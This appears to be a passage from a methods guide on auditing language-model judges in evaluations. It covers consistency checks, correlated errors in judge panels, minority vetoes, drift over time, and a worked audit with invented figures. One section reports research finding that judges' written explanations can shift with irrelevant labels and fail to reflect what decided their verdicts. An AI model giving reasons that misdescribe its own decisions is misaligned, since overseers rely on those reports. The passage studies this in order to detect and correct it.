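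The correlations show that better models tend to be more consistent, so checking consistency helps rule out poor judges, but it can't show that a particular judge is good. A judge that always prefers the longer answer would never reverse a verdict and would always produce a coherent ranking. In Tiwari's experiment, a second judge, Qwen2.5-7B, repeated its scores less often than LLaMA-3-8B but agreed slightly better with people. Norman and colleagues found high repeatability alongside severe position bias, which is possible because a judge that always chooses the answer shown first will do so every time.

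So an inconsistent judge is certainly making some mistakes, while a consistent one may or may not be, however inconsistent people are.

### Panels of judges

Combining several judges helps if they make different mistakes. If each pair of judges has errors that correlate at $c$, then averaging $k$ judges reduces the noise only as much as

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)c}$$

independent judges would. Five judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.7. Han and Kim's finding that three judges disagreed with voters together far more often than independent judges would suggests that such overlap is common.

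When judges share errors, their agreement can even be evidence that an answer is bad. Balasubramanian's *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* considers judges that tend to agree on bad answers and disagree on good ones. Suppose two judges are each right 60% of the time on both good and bad answers. On bad answers they always vote alike, so both accept 40% of them. On good answers they usually split, and both accept only 20%. If good and bad answers are equally common, an answer that both judges accept is twice as likely to be bad as good, yet a majority vote would accept it with full confidence. The paper instead proposes a model that estimates how strongly each pair of judges tends to agree, separately for good and bad answers, and weighs the votes accordingly. Without some expert labels, though, such a model must rely on its assumptions to determine which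 pattern of agreement belongs to good answers.

Voting also cannot correct a mistake that most of the judges make. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from the AICET centre at the National University of Singapore, reports that judges accepted over 96% of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of incorrect ones. Majority voting improved this only marginally. If five judges each accepted 75% of incorrect outputs and erred independently, a majority vote would do worse than a single judge, accepting about 90% of them.

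AICET proposes letting a minority veto an output instead. If the judges are independent and two rejections out of five are enough, the panel catches 37% of bad outputs and wrongly rejects 1.5% of good ones. If one rejection is enough, it catches 76% but wrongly rejects 18%. Real judges make overlapping errors, so the gains will be smaller, and choosing the number of vetoes again requires expert labels. Agreement within a panel is best used to decide which items experts should label. Items that split the panel deserve extra labels, but so does a random sample of the unanimous ones, because the judges may all have made the same error.

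### Do a judge's reasons explain its verdict?

A judge's explanation can sound right without describing what produced the verdict, so auditing explanations may not reliably replace collecting expert labels. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested this by changing the source labels on texts but not the texts themselves. Judges compared two summaries of a document, one by a language model and one by an older program that copies sentences from the source. The summaries appeared without labels, with correct labels, with swapped labels, or with a badge that looked credible but meant nothing.

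If the judges' explanations were based only on the summaries, the labels shouldn't affect them. Tapwal and colleagues report that labels and badges substantially affected both verdicts and explanations. They also measured how the explanation changed when the verdict stayed the same, to separate the effect on explanations from the effect on verdicts. For example, a judge might praise a summary as fluent under one label and as faithful to the source under the other.

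Another sign is a verdict that doesn't follow from the judge's own criteria. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) examined judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a chat benchmark. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, the criterion scores left more than 90% of the variance in verdicts unexplained. The scores for most criteria also correlated above 0.93, so nominally separate criteria measured nearly the same thing and provided little more information than a single score.

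Tapwal and colleagues' remedy is to have the judge first write notes on each criterion, with quotations from the source, and not let it edit them afterwards. The judge then scores each criterion from the notes alone and ranks the summaries by those scores. This made the judges much less sensitive to labels. A judge might still overlook a flaw or quote selectively, but an expert can check a quotation much faster than a general impression.

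Researchers can also test directly whether a judge's stated reason decided its verdict. If the judge rejects a research plan for lacking a control group, they can add one and run the judge again. If the judge still rejects the plan but gives a new reason, the missing control group probably didn't decide the first verdict. A single reversal could be chance, so researchers need to repeat the test on a few dozen plans and compare the results with those for plans that received an irrelevant addition.

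### When an audit goes out of date

Error rates apply only to the judge, prompt, experts and systems used to measure them. A provider may update the judge model without changing its name. New systems may make new kinds of errors, or write in a style that the judge scores more highly. The experts' standards can also change, particularly for novelty.

A judge tuned to expert ratings, such as the reward model that Bao and colleagues trained on scientists' ratings of hypotheses, reflects experts' views at the time the ratings were collected. The model's accuracy on held-out ratings from the same survey can't show how well it would predict ratings collected a year later. SciArena's check of repeat votes doesn't settle this either, because it covered too short a time for views in a field to change.

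A simple check for changed standards is to have current experts relabel some old items without seeing the old labels. If they match the old labels less often than each other's, standards have probably changed. With 50 items and about 80% agreement, the margin of error is around 11 points, so the check detects only large shifts. Training a tuned judge only on earlier ratings and testing it on the newest ones gives a more realistic estimate of its future performance than a random split does.

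### A worked audit

Suppose a team has a benchmark of 2,000 questions about cell biology, and systems A and B have answered all of them from the literature. The judge marks each answer as acceptable if its main claims are correct and its sources support them. It accepts 74% of A's answers and 78% of B's. With so many questions, the margin of error on the difference is under three points, so B seems to be the clear winner. (All numbers in this example are invented.)

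The team draws 100 questions at random. Three cell biologists label both answers to each question without seeing the system's name or the judge's verdict. At ten minutes per answer, the 600 labels take 100 hours. Two experts agree on 80% of answers, with a kappa of about 0.55, so the criterion is clear enough to continue.

The judge then takes the Alternative Annotator Test. With the allowance of 0.2, it wins against all three experts and passes. With 0.1, it wins against none. It is a passable substitute for a single expert, but that doesn't settle whether it is fair to both systems. For this, the team compares its verdicts with the experts' majority label, separately for A and B:

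| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts, all 2,000 answers | 74% | 78% |
| Judge accepts, 100 labelled answers | 72% | 76% |
| Experts accept, 100 labelled answers | 70% | 62% |
| Good answers the judge accepts | 63 of 70 | 57 of 62 |
| Bad answers the judge rejects | 21 of 30 | 19 of 38 |
| Score after average-miss correction | 72% | 64% |

The judge overscores A by two points and B by 14. After correction, A leads by eight points instead of trailing by four. The margin of error is now about 12 points, however, so the team can't yet say that A is better. The experts' labels alone would give the same eight-point lead with a margin of 13, so adding the 4,000 judge verdicts reduces the margin by only about one point.

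Using A's error rates for both systems would have made the result worse, giving 73% for A and 80% for B. Youden's J is 0.60 for A and 0.42 for B. The difference of 0.18 has a margin of error of 0.25, so the sample doesn't prove that the judge treats the systems differently. But as Fiedler warns, this doesn't mean that sharing the error rates is safe.

Next, the team reads the 19 bad answers from B that the judge accepted. If many of them cite real papers that don't support the claim, the judge needs excerpts from those papers. A reference answer may help where the literature has settled the question. If B's answers are longer, the team can shorten them without changing the claims and see whether the verdicts change. It could also use a style detector like Ji and colleagues', provided it also works on these answers. Finally, the team should plant errors in 50 answers that the experts accepted,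 for instance by reversing a finding or attaching the wrong source, and count how many the judge rejects.

Any change to the judge requires new labels, because a prompt adjusted to fit these 100 questions will look better on them than on others. The team therefore draws another 300 questions. To save time, two experts label each answer and a third decides only when they disagree, which takes about 2.2 labels per answer instead of three. If the judge stays the same and the rates hold, 400 labelled questions would reduce the margin to about seven points, just enough to confirm a lead of eight. If the team changes the judge, it has to regrade all 4,000 answers and estimate the correction from the new questions alone, and the margin will depend on how much the judge has improved. Until then, the team should report the judge's version and date, its error rates for each system, and the corrected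 difference with its margin, without naming a winner.
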